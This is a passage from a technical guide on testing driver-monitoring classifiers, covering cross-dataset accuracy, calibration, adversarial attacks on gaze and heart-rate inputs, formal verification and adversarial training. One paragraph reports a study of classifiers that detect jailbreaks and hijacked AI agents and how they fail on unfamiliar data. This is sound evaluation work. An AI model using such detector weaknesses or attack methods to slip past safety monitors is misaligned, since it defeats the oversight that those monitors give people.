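| MCDD | Mental fatigue | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| LAD | Monotonous driving | 81.8% | 92.7% |

Accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset, even though the classifier had more drivers to learn from. Part of the drop may come from the labels. In three datasets the drivers rated their own sleepiness, while in LAD independent raters judged it from video, so "drowsy" did not mean quite the same thing across datasets. The real gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the team stopped training when accuracy on the target dataset was highest, which is impossible to do for data that has not been collected yet.

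Four datasets are too few to show how much results vary between datasets. Many more are available in research on classifiers that flag attempts to extract harmful content from AI language models or to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a language model. In ordinary cross-validation, with every dataset in both the training and test data, AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

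One likely reason for the drop is that six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises which of these datasets a prompt came from, for example by its formatting, can infer the label from that alone. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But the drop was no smaller on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts barely changed the result. Fomin therefore does not claim that those shortcuts cause the drop.

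Results also vary widely around the average. On a dataset of hijacked agents that was absent from training, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks with one language model and none with another. Good results on several unfamiliar datasets therefore don't guarantee good results on the next one.

An alarm can reach widespread use before anyone outside the developer tests it on cases absent from its training. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The study compared the system's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while the developer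 had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the study examined, the system raised an alarm in 18% of stays, but only 12% of the alarms were correct and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

### Why accuracy misleads for rare events

The sepsis system's figures imply an accuracy of about 80%. A system that never raised an alarm would have scored 93%, since 93% of stays did not involve sepsis. Accuracy counts every case equally, so when the event is rare, it mostly measures how often the classifier raises no alarm.

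Overall accuracy also misleads when the event is common. In the LAD drowsiness data, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) labelled every sample "drowsy" and scored 75.6%, because 75.6% of the samples were drowsy. The best method scored 81.8%. Reporting the rates for awake and drowsy samples separately shows the difference between them more clearly. The best method recognised 57% of the awake samples and 94% of the drowsy ones, while the support vector machine recognised all of the drowsy samples but none of the awake ones.

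**Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the driver group or scenario type where the classifier does worst. It is noisy when groups are small. In the yellow-light study, each driver contributed about 48 approaches, so even if the classifier were 90% accurate for all 20 drivers, chance alone would put the worst score at around 82%. The actual worst score was 66%, far below that, so this driver really was harder to predict. Wei and colleagues attribute the low score to the driver stopping and going about equally often. An assessor should choose the groups before seeing the results and publish the number of cases in each group next to its score.

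Groups can also be defined by type of event. At one setting, BATON's takeover classifier caught 79% of takeovers in which the driver switched off only the steering assistance, but 30% of those in which steering and speed assistance went off together.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. When a classifier gives a 20% chance that a driver will miss a request, drivers should miss about 20% of those requests. To check this, an assessor sorts the test cases into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of drivers who failed to respond.

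Balancing the classes during training disturbs calibration. Suppose drivers miss 10% of requests, but the developer adds synthetic examples until missed requests make up half of the training data. The classifier then overstates the odds of a miss by a factor of nine, so a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a true one of about 10%, and 80% to about 31%. A developer who knows the real rate can correct this, but the rate may differ between groups of drivers, so the developer has to check calibration on drivers absent from training.

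### False alarms per hour and warning time

AUPRC summarises all possible thresholds, but a car has to use one. A more practical measure is how many events the classifier catches when its false alarms are held to a level drivers will tolerate. That level needs a time unit, because a classifier that makes a decision every three seconds makes 1,200 an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would give drivers about 12 false alarms an hour.

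Wang and colleagues allowed one false alarm per hour. At that limit, their best takeover classifier detected 28% of takeovers (61 of 217) by drivers absent from its training data, with about 16 false alarms over 16 hours of driving. Changing the limit made little difference, as the same model detected 29.5% at two false alarms per hour and 26.7% at one every two hours. The classifier apparently detects about a quarter of takeovers easily and has little ability to detect the rest.

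At one false alarm per hour, the classifier detected 24% of takeovers at least two seconds before the assistance switched off and 12% at least three seconds before. These figures include cases where the driver was already braking or steering. Without data on the driver's actions, the best model detected 2 of 92 takeovers. The best result for predicting when drivers would switch assistance on was 7%.

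The 28% may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the threshold on the test drivers. A manufacturer has to fix the threshold before selling the car, and the same threshold could produce more than one false alarm per hour with other drivers. A stricter test would set the threshold on one group of drivers and report both detection and false alarms on another.

The driving model in openpilot, which is already in use, estimates the probability that the driver will disengage it, and the original logs for some of BATON's recorded drives include those estimates. On the test drives with logs, openpilot's predictor had an AUPRC of 0.293 for takeovers, against a base rate of 0.122. BATON's tree-based classifier scored 0.771 on the same data.

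That comparison covers only five drives with 30 takeovers. The drives were also unusually easy, since the same classifier scored 0.479 on the full test set. Wang and colleagues had also trained their classifier for exactly this task, while openpilot's developers had not. The result does show that a predictor in everyday use can perform well above chance and still miss a signal that a fairly simple classifier detects in the car's own data.

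## Measuring how small a change flips the decision

Tests on new drivers and datasets show how often a classifier is wrong, but not how small an input change would make its correct answers wrong. To measure that, an assessor has to decide which input changes to allow, then search for the smallest one that flips each decision.

### Choosing which changes to allow

The perturbation budget ε should reflect something that could alter the inputs in practice. Sensor noise is the easiest case because an assessor can measure it by running the production sensor next to a more accurate one, but a single number may not describe it. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the readings of a lidar, a laser distance sensor, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Gaussian noise shifts every reading by a random amount, while pixel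 noise replaces a few readings entirely, as a raindrop or a dead sensor element might. A limit on the size of each change suits Gaussian noise, but pixel noise needs a limit on how many readings change.

A deliberate attacker chooses the most damaging change available, which need not be small. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two self-driving programs in a simulator. One attack imitated sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, and another imitated electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to it. Only the third, which added ghost objects digitally, kept every change within an ε. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by 99% in the worst case. All the tests used one 1,130-metre route, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other roads. For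 a takeover classifier, the most likely attacker may be a driver who wants to keep reading and so has a reason to look attentive.

Natural variation, such as sunglasses or a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount, usually changes many inputs together, so an assessor can limit the size of the cause instead of the change in each input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics benchmark that limits how far the camera moves and calculates how much each pixel can change within that limit. The example movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a real camera mount might shift. Natural variation can also change the correct answer. For example, coffee may raise a driver's pulse and make the driver more alert, in which case a different prediction is not an error.

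Worst-case errors can change a classifier's score much more than typical noise does. Suppose a classifier adds up 21 inputs with equal weight *w*, and each input may be wrong by up to ε. If every error pushes the same way, the score changes by 21*w*ε. Independent random errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the change is only about 2.6*w*ε. If a driver's score is 10*w*ε from the boundary, random errors would flip the decision less than once in 10,000 readings, but an attacker could flip it every time. Errors with a shared cause fall in between. For example, if eye-tracking glasses slip down the driver's nose, all the gaze measurements shift at once.

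### Limits for gaze, pulse, pedals and activities

Research on images usually applies the same ε to every pixel. That makes little sense for a takeover classifier, whose inputs include seconds, percentages and named activities. A better definition gives each input *j* its own limit ε_j and adds conditions that the altered record must meet:

allowed(*x*) = all *x*′ with |*x*′_j − *x*_j| ≤ ε_j for each numeric input, fixed inputs unchanged, and a combination of values that a real driver could produce

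Here is an illustrative set of limits:

| Input | Permitted change | Condition on the altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds since last glance at the road | ±0.2 s | Not below zero |
| Heart rate variability | Each recorded heartbeat moves by up to 5 ms | Recompute every pulse measure |
| Brake pedal | ±1% of its travel | Between 0% and 100% |
| Activity | Any activity that the cabin camera confuses with the true one | Exactly one activity, consistent with gaze |
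| Gender, questionnaire answers | None | Same as recorded |

The pulse row sets its limit on the heartbeats because pulse measures depend on one another. The inputs in *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) included the minimum, mean and maximum heart rate. An attack that changed each one separately could produce a minimum above the maximum, which cannot happen if the attack moves the heartbeats and recomputes the measures.

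Activities need a different rule because a developer usually represents four activities as four columns, with a 1 in the column for the current activity and 0 in the rest. A small numeric change might produce 0.7 "reading" and 0.3 "phone", which is an impossible record. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that therefore offers each attack with and without constraints. The constrained version sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0, and rounds values that have to be whole numbers. Comparing the two versions shows how many of the flips depend on impossible records.

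AURORA also gives less weight to flips that require large changes. Its threshold for "large" is the sum of the absolute medians of the numeric inputs, plus 2 for each categorical input. But a median measures an input's typical size rather than how much it varies. DeepTake's distances to the hazard range from 98 to 131 metres, so in raw units their median would add at least 98 to the threshold, about three times the width of the recorded range. A measured sensor error is a safer basis for the threshold.

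Many published attacks leave out some of these conditions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 33 kept unchangeable inputs fixed, 38 respected value ranges and encodings, and only 13 did both and preserved the relationships between inputs. Leaving out conditions makes a classifier look more fragile than it is, because some of the flips could never occur.

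### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest flip has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score *s* = *w*·*x* + *b* and answers "will respond" if the score is positive. If every input may change by up to ε, the most damaging change moves each one by exactly ε in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The score then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the decision reaches the boundary at

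ε_min = |*w*·*x* + *b*| / Σ|*w*_j|

Suppose the classifier has two inputs, measured in standard deviations, with weights of 0.5 and 3.0, and a driver's score is 0.7. The score reaches the decision boundary when both inputs move 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 standard deviations toward it. If one standard deviation of the last-glance time is 3 seconds, that is a shift of 0.6 seconds, three times an eye-tracker error of 0.2 seconds.

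The smallest change that flips the decision depends on which inputs may change. Moving only the heavily weighted input takes 0.7/3.0 = 0.23 standard deviations. If that input is fixed, the other has to move by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, seven times the original distance. If each input *j* has its own limit ε_j, a flip is possible when Σ|*w*_j|ε_j is at least |*s*|.

Testing one input at a time can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. If a classifier has 21 inputs with a weight of 0.5 each and the score is 0.7, a single input must move by 1.4 standard deviations to flip the decision, but all 21 together can flip it by moving only 0.067 standard deviations each.

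### Attacking a neural network with its gradient

Near a given input, a neural network's gradient plays the role that fixed weights play in a linear model. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change each measurement to make the correct answer less likely.

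The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size:

*x*_adv = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each input, so every input moves up or down by ε. For the two-input linear classifier, this finds the worst change. A network's boundary can curve, so a single large step may miss a flip that lies within the limit. Suppose a network predicts "will not respond" only for pupils between 5.0 and 5.4 mm, and a driver's pupils measure 4.9 mm. With a limit of 1 mm, FGSM jumps past the band to 5.9 mm and finds no flip.

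Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*_(k+1) = Π(*x*_k + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*f*(*x*_k), *y*)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed input if a step goes too far. With steps of 0.1 mm, PGD enters the band almost immediately. Assessors usually repeat the attack from several random starting points because one run can get stuck. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers of one VNN-COMP image benchmark ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts to remove images whose classification it could flip.

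Both attacks can be adapted to mixed inputs by giving each input j its own ε_j, set to zero for fixed inputs. However, they still cannot change the activity with any ε below 0.5. For example, if "reading" starts at 1 and "phone" at 0, an attack with ε = 0.3 can bring them only to 0.7 and 0.3, so "reading" remains the largest. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found the same bias towards numeric features in practice. When FGSM and a simple iterated version attacked neural networks on one group of mixed datasets, they changed 99% of the numeric features and none of the categorical ones. PGD was the only attack in the benchmark without a strong bias of this kind.

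A classifier that relies heavily on the driver's activity could pass a test that alters only the numeric inputs. There are only four permitted activities, so an assessor can avoid this by substituting each one in turn and attacking the numeric inputs each time. A misread activity is a realistic error to test for, since Morales-Alvarez and colleagues' classifier often mistook phone calls for ordinary driving in a real car.

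### Attacks on tree models

Gradient attacks fail on decision trees, including BATON's XGBoost model, even when the trees are not robust. A tree's output is constant until an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For a single tree, an assessor can calculate the smallest flip exactly. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a box in input space. Suppose a tree predicts "will not respond" only when the last glance was more than 4 seconds ago and the speed is above 100 km/h. A driver who last glanced 3.9 seconds ago and is travelling at 97 km/h is 0.1 seconds and 3 km/h from that box. If the limits on the change are 0.2 seconds and 2 km/h, reaching the box takes half the allowed change in time but 1.5 times the allowed change in speed, so this flip is outside the limits. Repeating the calculation for every leaf with a different prediction gives the smallest flip.

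A model with 100 trees adds up the outputs of 100 leaves, one from each tree, so there are very many possible combinations. Integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices, can search them and prove that it has found the smallest change that flips the decision, but it can be slow. Changing the inputs repeatedly and checking the output each time takes less computation.

Vitorino and colleagues attacked drowsiness classifiers that used 18 heart-rate measures from 14 people. The attack used only each model's predictions and kept its changes within value ranges and combinations learned from the data. It ran for up to 30 rounds and aimed to get every "drowsy" case classified as "awake". Before the attack, six models had F1 scores between 75% and 82%. Afterwards, only an XGBoost model using 90 seconds of heartbeats stayed above 60%, and the support vector machines' scores fell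 the most.

These results show that realistic-looking changes can hide drowsiness, but not how small the changes were, because the attack had no fixed ε. The starting scores are also probably too high. Neighbouring recordings overlapped by half, and the team assigned them to training and test sets at random, so many test recordings shared heartbeats with training recordings.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

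When an attack finds a change that flips the decision, anyone can confirm it by running the altered input through the classifier. An attack that finds nothing is inconclusive, because either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak.

One common cause of weak attacks is a masked gradient, which gives the attack no useful direction even though a small change would flip the decision. Multiplying every number in the linear example by 100 produces one. The weights become 50 and 300 and the score becomes 70. Every decision stays the same, and the boundary is still 70/350 = 0.2 standard deviations away. But the probability of "will respond" is now so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, as it was in training, so software that uses the rounded probability computes a gradient of zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and a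 careless evaluator would conclude that the classifier is perfectly robust. Attacking the score instead of the probability restores the gradient.

Rounding the inputs has a similar effect. If a program rounds pupil size to the nearest 0.5 mm before passing it to the network, small changes usually have no effect, and the gradient is zero. But a change from 4.24 to 4.26 mm can still flip the answer. An assessor can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, then test the altered input on the complete program. Random noise inside a classifier also disrupts attacks, but averaging the gradient over many runs usually helps.

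Several inexpensive checks can expose a weak attack:

| Check | Result that points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Raise ε until every valid input is allowed | Some decisions never flip, though the classifier gives both answers |
| Compare FGSM with PGD at the same ε | FGSM flips more decisions |
| Add steps and random starts | The number of flips keeps rising |
| Try random changes or another gradient-free attack | It flips decisions that the gradient attack missed |
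| Count gradients that are exactly zero | There are many |
| Attack a classifier whose nearest flip is known | The attack misses the flip |

The linear example can serve for the last check, since any sound attack should succeed just above 0.2. Passing all six checks still doesn't prove that no flip exists. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in which the designers hid some flips where PGD has difficulty finding them.

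### Proving that no flip exists

Formal verification covers every input within a limit, including those that no attack would try. The verifier takes the network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of a bad output, and searches for an allowed input that produces the bad output. It returns "SAT" (satisfiable) if it finds one and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) if it proves that none exists. If it runs out of time, it has shown neither.

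One way to build a proof is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. In the linear example with ε = 0.1, the score can differ from 0.7 by at most 0.35, so it stays between 0.35 and 1.05 and the answer cannot change.

With hidden layers, such ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but treating the two ranges as independent gives a range of −1 to 1. Verifiers therefore track how values depend on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds. If these are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases.

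Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the network is linear and easy to check. A network of DeepTake's shape has 45 hidden units. If all were rectified linear units, they would allow 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, patterns of zero and non-zero outputs. Within a small region of inputs, most units never switch between the two, so a verifier usually needs to consider only a tiny fraction of these patterns.

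A proof of safety covers only the inputs within the limits set for it. Bellotti and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to check their neural network for parking in three near-collision situations. They asked whether the network could, for instance, combine at least 90% throttle with a sharp left turn. Without noise, all six queries returned UNSAT, meaning that the network could not produce the dangerous output. They then tested 1,000 noisy readings at each noise level, and in one test 11% of the readings led to the dangerous output. Each query covered a single reading because they left input ranges to future work, so the proofs showed little more than running the network on those readings would have.

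### Checking a takeover-time network with Marabou

Grese and Pasareanu analysed a takeover-time network together with Pakdamanian, DeepTake's lead author. Their guide, Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model*, uses the example of a classifier that labels a driver's reaction time as fast, medium or slow. It describes three questions for Marabou, which converts a network and a question into constraints that a solver can check:

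| Check | Statement to prove for a recorded driver *x* |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | No *x*′ within distance δ of *x* changes the label |
| Targeted robustness | No *x*′ within distance δ of *x* receives one particular wrong label |
| Sensitivity | No change of up to δ in a single input changes the label |

The assessor repeats each query with different values of δ to find where the verifier stops proving safety and starts finding flips. If the verifier proves 0.1 safe and finds a flip at 0.3, the next query uses 0.2. Ten more queries after that, each halving the gap, narrow it to about 0.0001.

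Targeted robustness is useful because some errors matter much more than others. Grese and Pasareanu suggest proving that the network never labels a fast response "slow". For safety, it is more important to prove that the network never labels a slow response "fast", because a slow driver may then get too little time to respond. The targeted distance is never shorter than the local one, because targeted robustness rules out only one wrong label.

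The sensitivity check can measure increases and decreases separately. With the 4-second threshold on the last glance, the decision for a driver at 3.9 seconds flips after an increase of just over 0.1 seconds, but no decrease flips it. For this driver, a tracker error is therefore a problem only if it overestimates the time. As the 21-input example showed, however, the joint distance can be small even when the distance for each separate input is large.

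Grese and Pasareanu also build verified regions from clusters of similar records, which should make them larger than the regions around individual drivers. The label-guided k-means algorithm groups the records until each cluster contains only one label. Marabou then searches for the largest distance from the cluster's centre within which the network always gives that label. The guide explains the method but gives no distances, so it doesn't establish how robust the takeover network is.

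Mixed data is a problem for this method because the centre of a cluster is an average, and the average of a driver reading and a driver using a phone is half of each activity. An assessor could build separate clusters for each activity, or use the real driver nearest the centre.

The proof also covers only the network's label, not the driver's behaviour. If every recorded driver in a region responded quickly, the method treats "fast" as the correct label for the whole region. Two drivers with nearly identical measurements can still respond differently, in which case a network proven to label both "fast" is wrong about one of them.

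### What verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best guide to what current verification tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

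| 2026 benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Typical time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Classifying sentences for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

A network of DeepTake's shape, with 21 inputs and three output classes, has about 1,000 parameters, so its size should not be an obstacle to verification. Marabou was not among the tools entered in 2026, but a team starting now has other options with recent results.

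Verifiers can still run out of time on larger image networks. On six networks trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. For one of these networks, it proved 60.3% of the test images both correct and robust and ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the network's true robust accuracy at that ε lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. A careful assessor reports both the upper limit found by an attack and the lower limit established by completed proofs.

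Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 955 for Agate, whose developer partly blames a late software bug for its poor performance. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 3,108 problems solved and no incorrect results. Counterexamples are easy to confirm by running the network, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that another program can check. For a safety case, it makes sense to run a second verifier that uses different methods.

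The network's decision in the car could also differ from the proven one when its score is extremely close to the boundary, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic while a car's computer rounds numbers. An assessor can allow for this by requiring a small margin in the score.

### How far a proof reaches

Verified regions cover almost none of the input space. A region that extends a tenth of each input's range in both directions covers a fifth of that range. With 21 inputs, it covers 0.2²¹ of the whole space, or about 2 parts in 10¹⁵, and regions around all 765 DeepTake events would together cover less than two trillionths. Most of the remaining space consists of combinations that no driver could produce, so the uncovered share is not a probability of failure. But it also includes drivers at night, whose pupils are wider than those of anyone in the simulator, and a proof about the recorded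 drivers does not cover them. A verifier also cannot vary rain, because DeepTake has no input for it.

Proofs can cover much wider regions when engineers can state a rule that should hold everywhere. In one set of VNN-COMP control problems, verifiers must check every possible state of a system, which is practical because there are only two to six inputs and known equations describe the motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car with a neural network controller avoids collisions on a modelled highway, however long the trip. For a takeover network, a developer could try to prove that a longer time since the last glance never makes the predicted response faster. Experiments would still be needed to test whether real drivers follow that rule.

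Even a proof about an entire model depends on how well the model matches the road. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified the neural network controller of a small autonomous racing car and then drove the car. They found that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in conditions similar to the modelled environment. No comparable model exists for how a driver who has been reading for ten minutes will respond on a wet road at night.

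## Adversarial training against small input changes

When an attack or a verifier finds small input changes that flip a classifier's decisions, the developer can retrain the classifier so that only larger changes flip them. The standard method is adversarial training, which replaces each training record with its most damaging version within the perturbation budget. DeepTake calls for this method in its limitations section.

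### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average loss on the recorded data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside that average:

min over *w* of (1/*n*) Σ [ max over allowed δᵢ of ℓ(*f*_w(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to one record can cause while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss. If the inner maximum is small for a record, the loss on that record stays small under every allowed change, whichever attack produces it.

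A neural network has no formula for the inner maximum, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack described earlier:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled records.
2. For each record, start from a random allowed input nearby and run PGD for perhaps ten steps, leaving the weights alone.
3. Compute the loss on the altered records, using the original labels.
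4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Draw the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the worst change depends on the weights and the weights have just moved.

Step 3 assumes that the change would not alter what the driver does. For takeover data, step 2 also has to try each permitted activity in turn, as in testing.

The method depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at clearly different images but with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a gradient attack could not easily find a much worse change. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

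### What a budget does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the inner maximum does have a formula. Let *y* be +1 for "will respond" and −1 for "will not". The margin *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is positive when the classifier is right. If every input may move by up to ε, input *j* can lower the margin by at most ε|*w*_j|, and these reductions add up:

worst margin = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) − ε Σ|*w*_j|

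A developer can therefore train a linear classifier adversarially without running an attack, by subtracting the same amount from every margin and training as usual. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) derives this for logistic regression and compares it with the lasso, which adds a multiple of Σ|*w*_j| to the loss. Both methods discourage large weights, but the lasso penalty keeps pushing them towards zero even when the classifier does well, whereas the subtracted term has little effect once the margins are large.

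The subtraction also decides which cues survive. Suppose the cues are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Cue *j* averages +μ_j among drivers who respond and −μ_j among those who don't, and the two classes are equally common. With positive weights, the worst margin has mean Σ*w*_j(μ_j − ε) and standard deviation √(Σ*w*_j²), so

robust accuracy = Φ( Σ*w*_j(μ_j − ε) / √(Σ*w*_j²) )

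where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. If μ_j is smaller than ε, any weight on that cue makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, so its best weight is zero. The best weights for the other cues are proportional to μ_j − ε. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that this rule, known as soft thresholding, gives an optimal linear classifier.

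Take a weak cue with class means at ±0.2, a strong cue with class means at ±2.0, and ε = 0.3. Ordinary training weights them in the ratio 0.2 to 2.0. Adversarial training gives the weak cue 0 and the strong cue 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. Whether that matters depends on how many weak cues there are:

| Weak cues beside the strong one | Ordinary training: clean / robust accuracy | Adversarial training: clean / robust accuracy |
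|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% / 95.4% | 97.7% / 95.5% |
| 20 | 98.6% / 91.5% | 97.7% / 95.5% |
| 100 | 99.8% / 69.0% | 97.7% / 95.5% |

Weak cues are useful to a classifier when there are many of them, because their independent errors cancel. But an attacker can shift all the cues in the same direction at once, so that the errors add up.

The rule depends on how a cue's separation compares with ε, not on why the cue predicts the label. A shortcut with class means at ±2.0 keeps its weight, and a budget of 0.3 is too small to flip a yes-or-no cue such as tablet use. Adversarial training can therefore leave a classifier relying on fewer cues than before, although DeepTake raised the concern that the classifier already relied on too few.

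Similar results hold for linear regression, which would suit predicting takeover time in seconds. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that a per-input budget produces sparse solutions, in which many weights are exactly zero. Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, finds that when records outnumber parameters and the inputs are symmetric around zero, adversarial training can coincide with the lasso or with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. When parameters outnumber records, every budget below a threshold gives the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. A lasso model is therefore a low-compute baseline that any more elaborate robust method should beat.

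### Choosing a training method

The main methods differ in which worst case they train on and how much computation they use to find it. The computation figures below are rough multiples of what ordinary training requires.

| Method | What it changes | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Trains on the worst change that PGD finds | About 11 times with ten steps | The default for a small network |
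| TRADES | Trains on the recorded input and separately penalises a changed output nearby | Similar to PGD training | When clean accuracy needs protecting |
| Virtual adversarial training | Penalises a changed output without using the label | Two to three times | When unlabelled recordings are plentiful |
| Fast single-step training | Replaces PGD with one FGSM step from a random start | About twice | When the network is too large for PGD |
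| Adversarial weight perturbation | Also trains against a small worst-case change to the weights | Slightly more than the method it extends | When robust accuracy falls late in training |
| Realistic constrained examples | Limits the attack to records that could occur | From negligible to very high, depending on the search | Mixed numeric and named inputs |
| Robust tree ensembles | Picks each split assuming the worst about records near the threshold | Moderately more than ordinary trees | XGBoost and similar models |
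| Interval bound training | Trains on a computed worst-case output | About twice | A small network that must come with proofs |
| Randomised smoothing | Answers by a vote over many noisy copies of the input | Cheap training, but hundreds of runs or more per answer | A large network with time to spare in use |

TRADES minimises a sum of two terms:

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over allowed δ of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ))

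*D* measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. A larger β makes the predictions more stable but worsens the fit. Only the first term needs a label. Virtual adversarial training applies a similar second term to both labelled and unlabelled records, usually with one quick gradient estimate of the worst direction of input change.

Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD quickly falls to nearly zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. A developer who tests only with the attack used in training will miss this failure. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) links it to features that predict the label well but that a small input change can alter.

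Tree models need a different method because their gradients are zero almost everywhere. To evaluate a split at 4 seconds since the last glance, with ε = 0.2 seconds, a robust tree-training algorithm allows every record between 3.8 and 4.2 seconds to fall on either side and scores the split by the worst-case assignment. This favours thresholds with few records nearby.

The last two rows of the table are certified methods, which come with proofs of robustness. Interval bound training passes a range of inputs through the network and trains on the worst end of the output range. In the earlier linear example, where the score could fall from 0.7 to 0.35, it would train as if the score were 0.35. With hidden layers, the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so the network has to become smoother than the budget requires, which usually lowers its clean accuracy.

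Randomised smoothing adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If a two-class classifier gives the same answer on a share *p* of noisy copies, no input change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the vote. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, that length is 0.64. A change that moves all 21 inputs by ε has length ε√21, so the guarantee covers simultaneous changes of up to 0.14 in every input. In practice the developer has to estimate *p* and use a cautious lower bound. Normal noise also makes no sense for an input that names an activity.

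For a network of DeepTake's size, PGD adds negligible training time, and constrained PGD training is the natural first choice. Training time matters more for networks that process raw signals. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) needed almost six hours of ordinary training per heart-signal network, and using ten-step PGD from the start would increase that to more than two and a half days.

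### The driver drowsiness study

The closest published test to takeover prediction is the drowsiness study by Vitorino and colleagues, whose attack on ordinarily trained models was described earlier. The 14 participants, averaging 23 years old, each took reaction-time tests in three sessions while increasingly short of sleep. The team used each person's first session as a baseline and labelled a whole later session "drowsy" if most of its reaction times were more than three standard deviations slower.

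The team cut the heart recordings into overlapping windows of 60 to 210 seconds and computed 31 measures for each, such as mean heart rate, beat-to-beat variation and the strength of slow and fast rhythms. It tried support vector machines, *k*-nearest neighbours (which copies the majority label of the most similar records) and two tree ensembles, XGBoost and LightGBM. It then used SHAP rankings to cut the inputs to 18 without lowering the F1 of any of the six best combinations of model and window.

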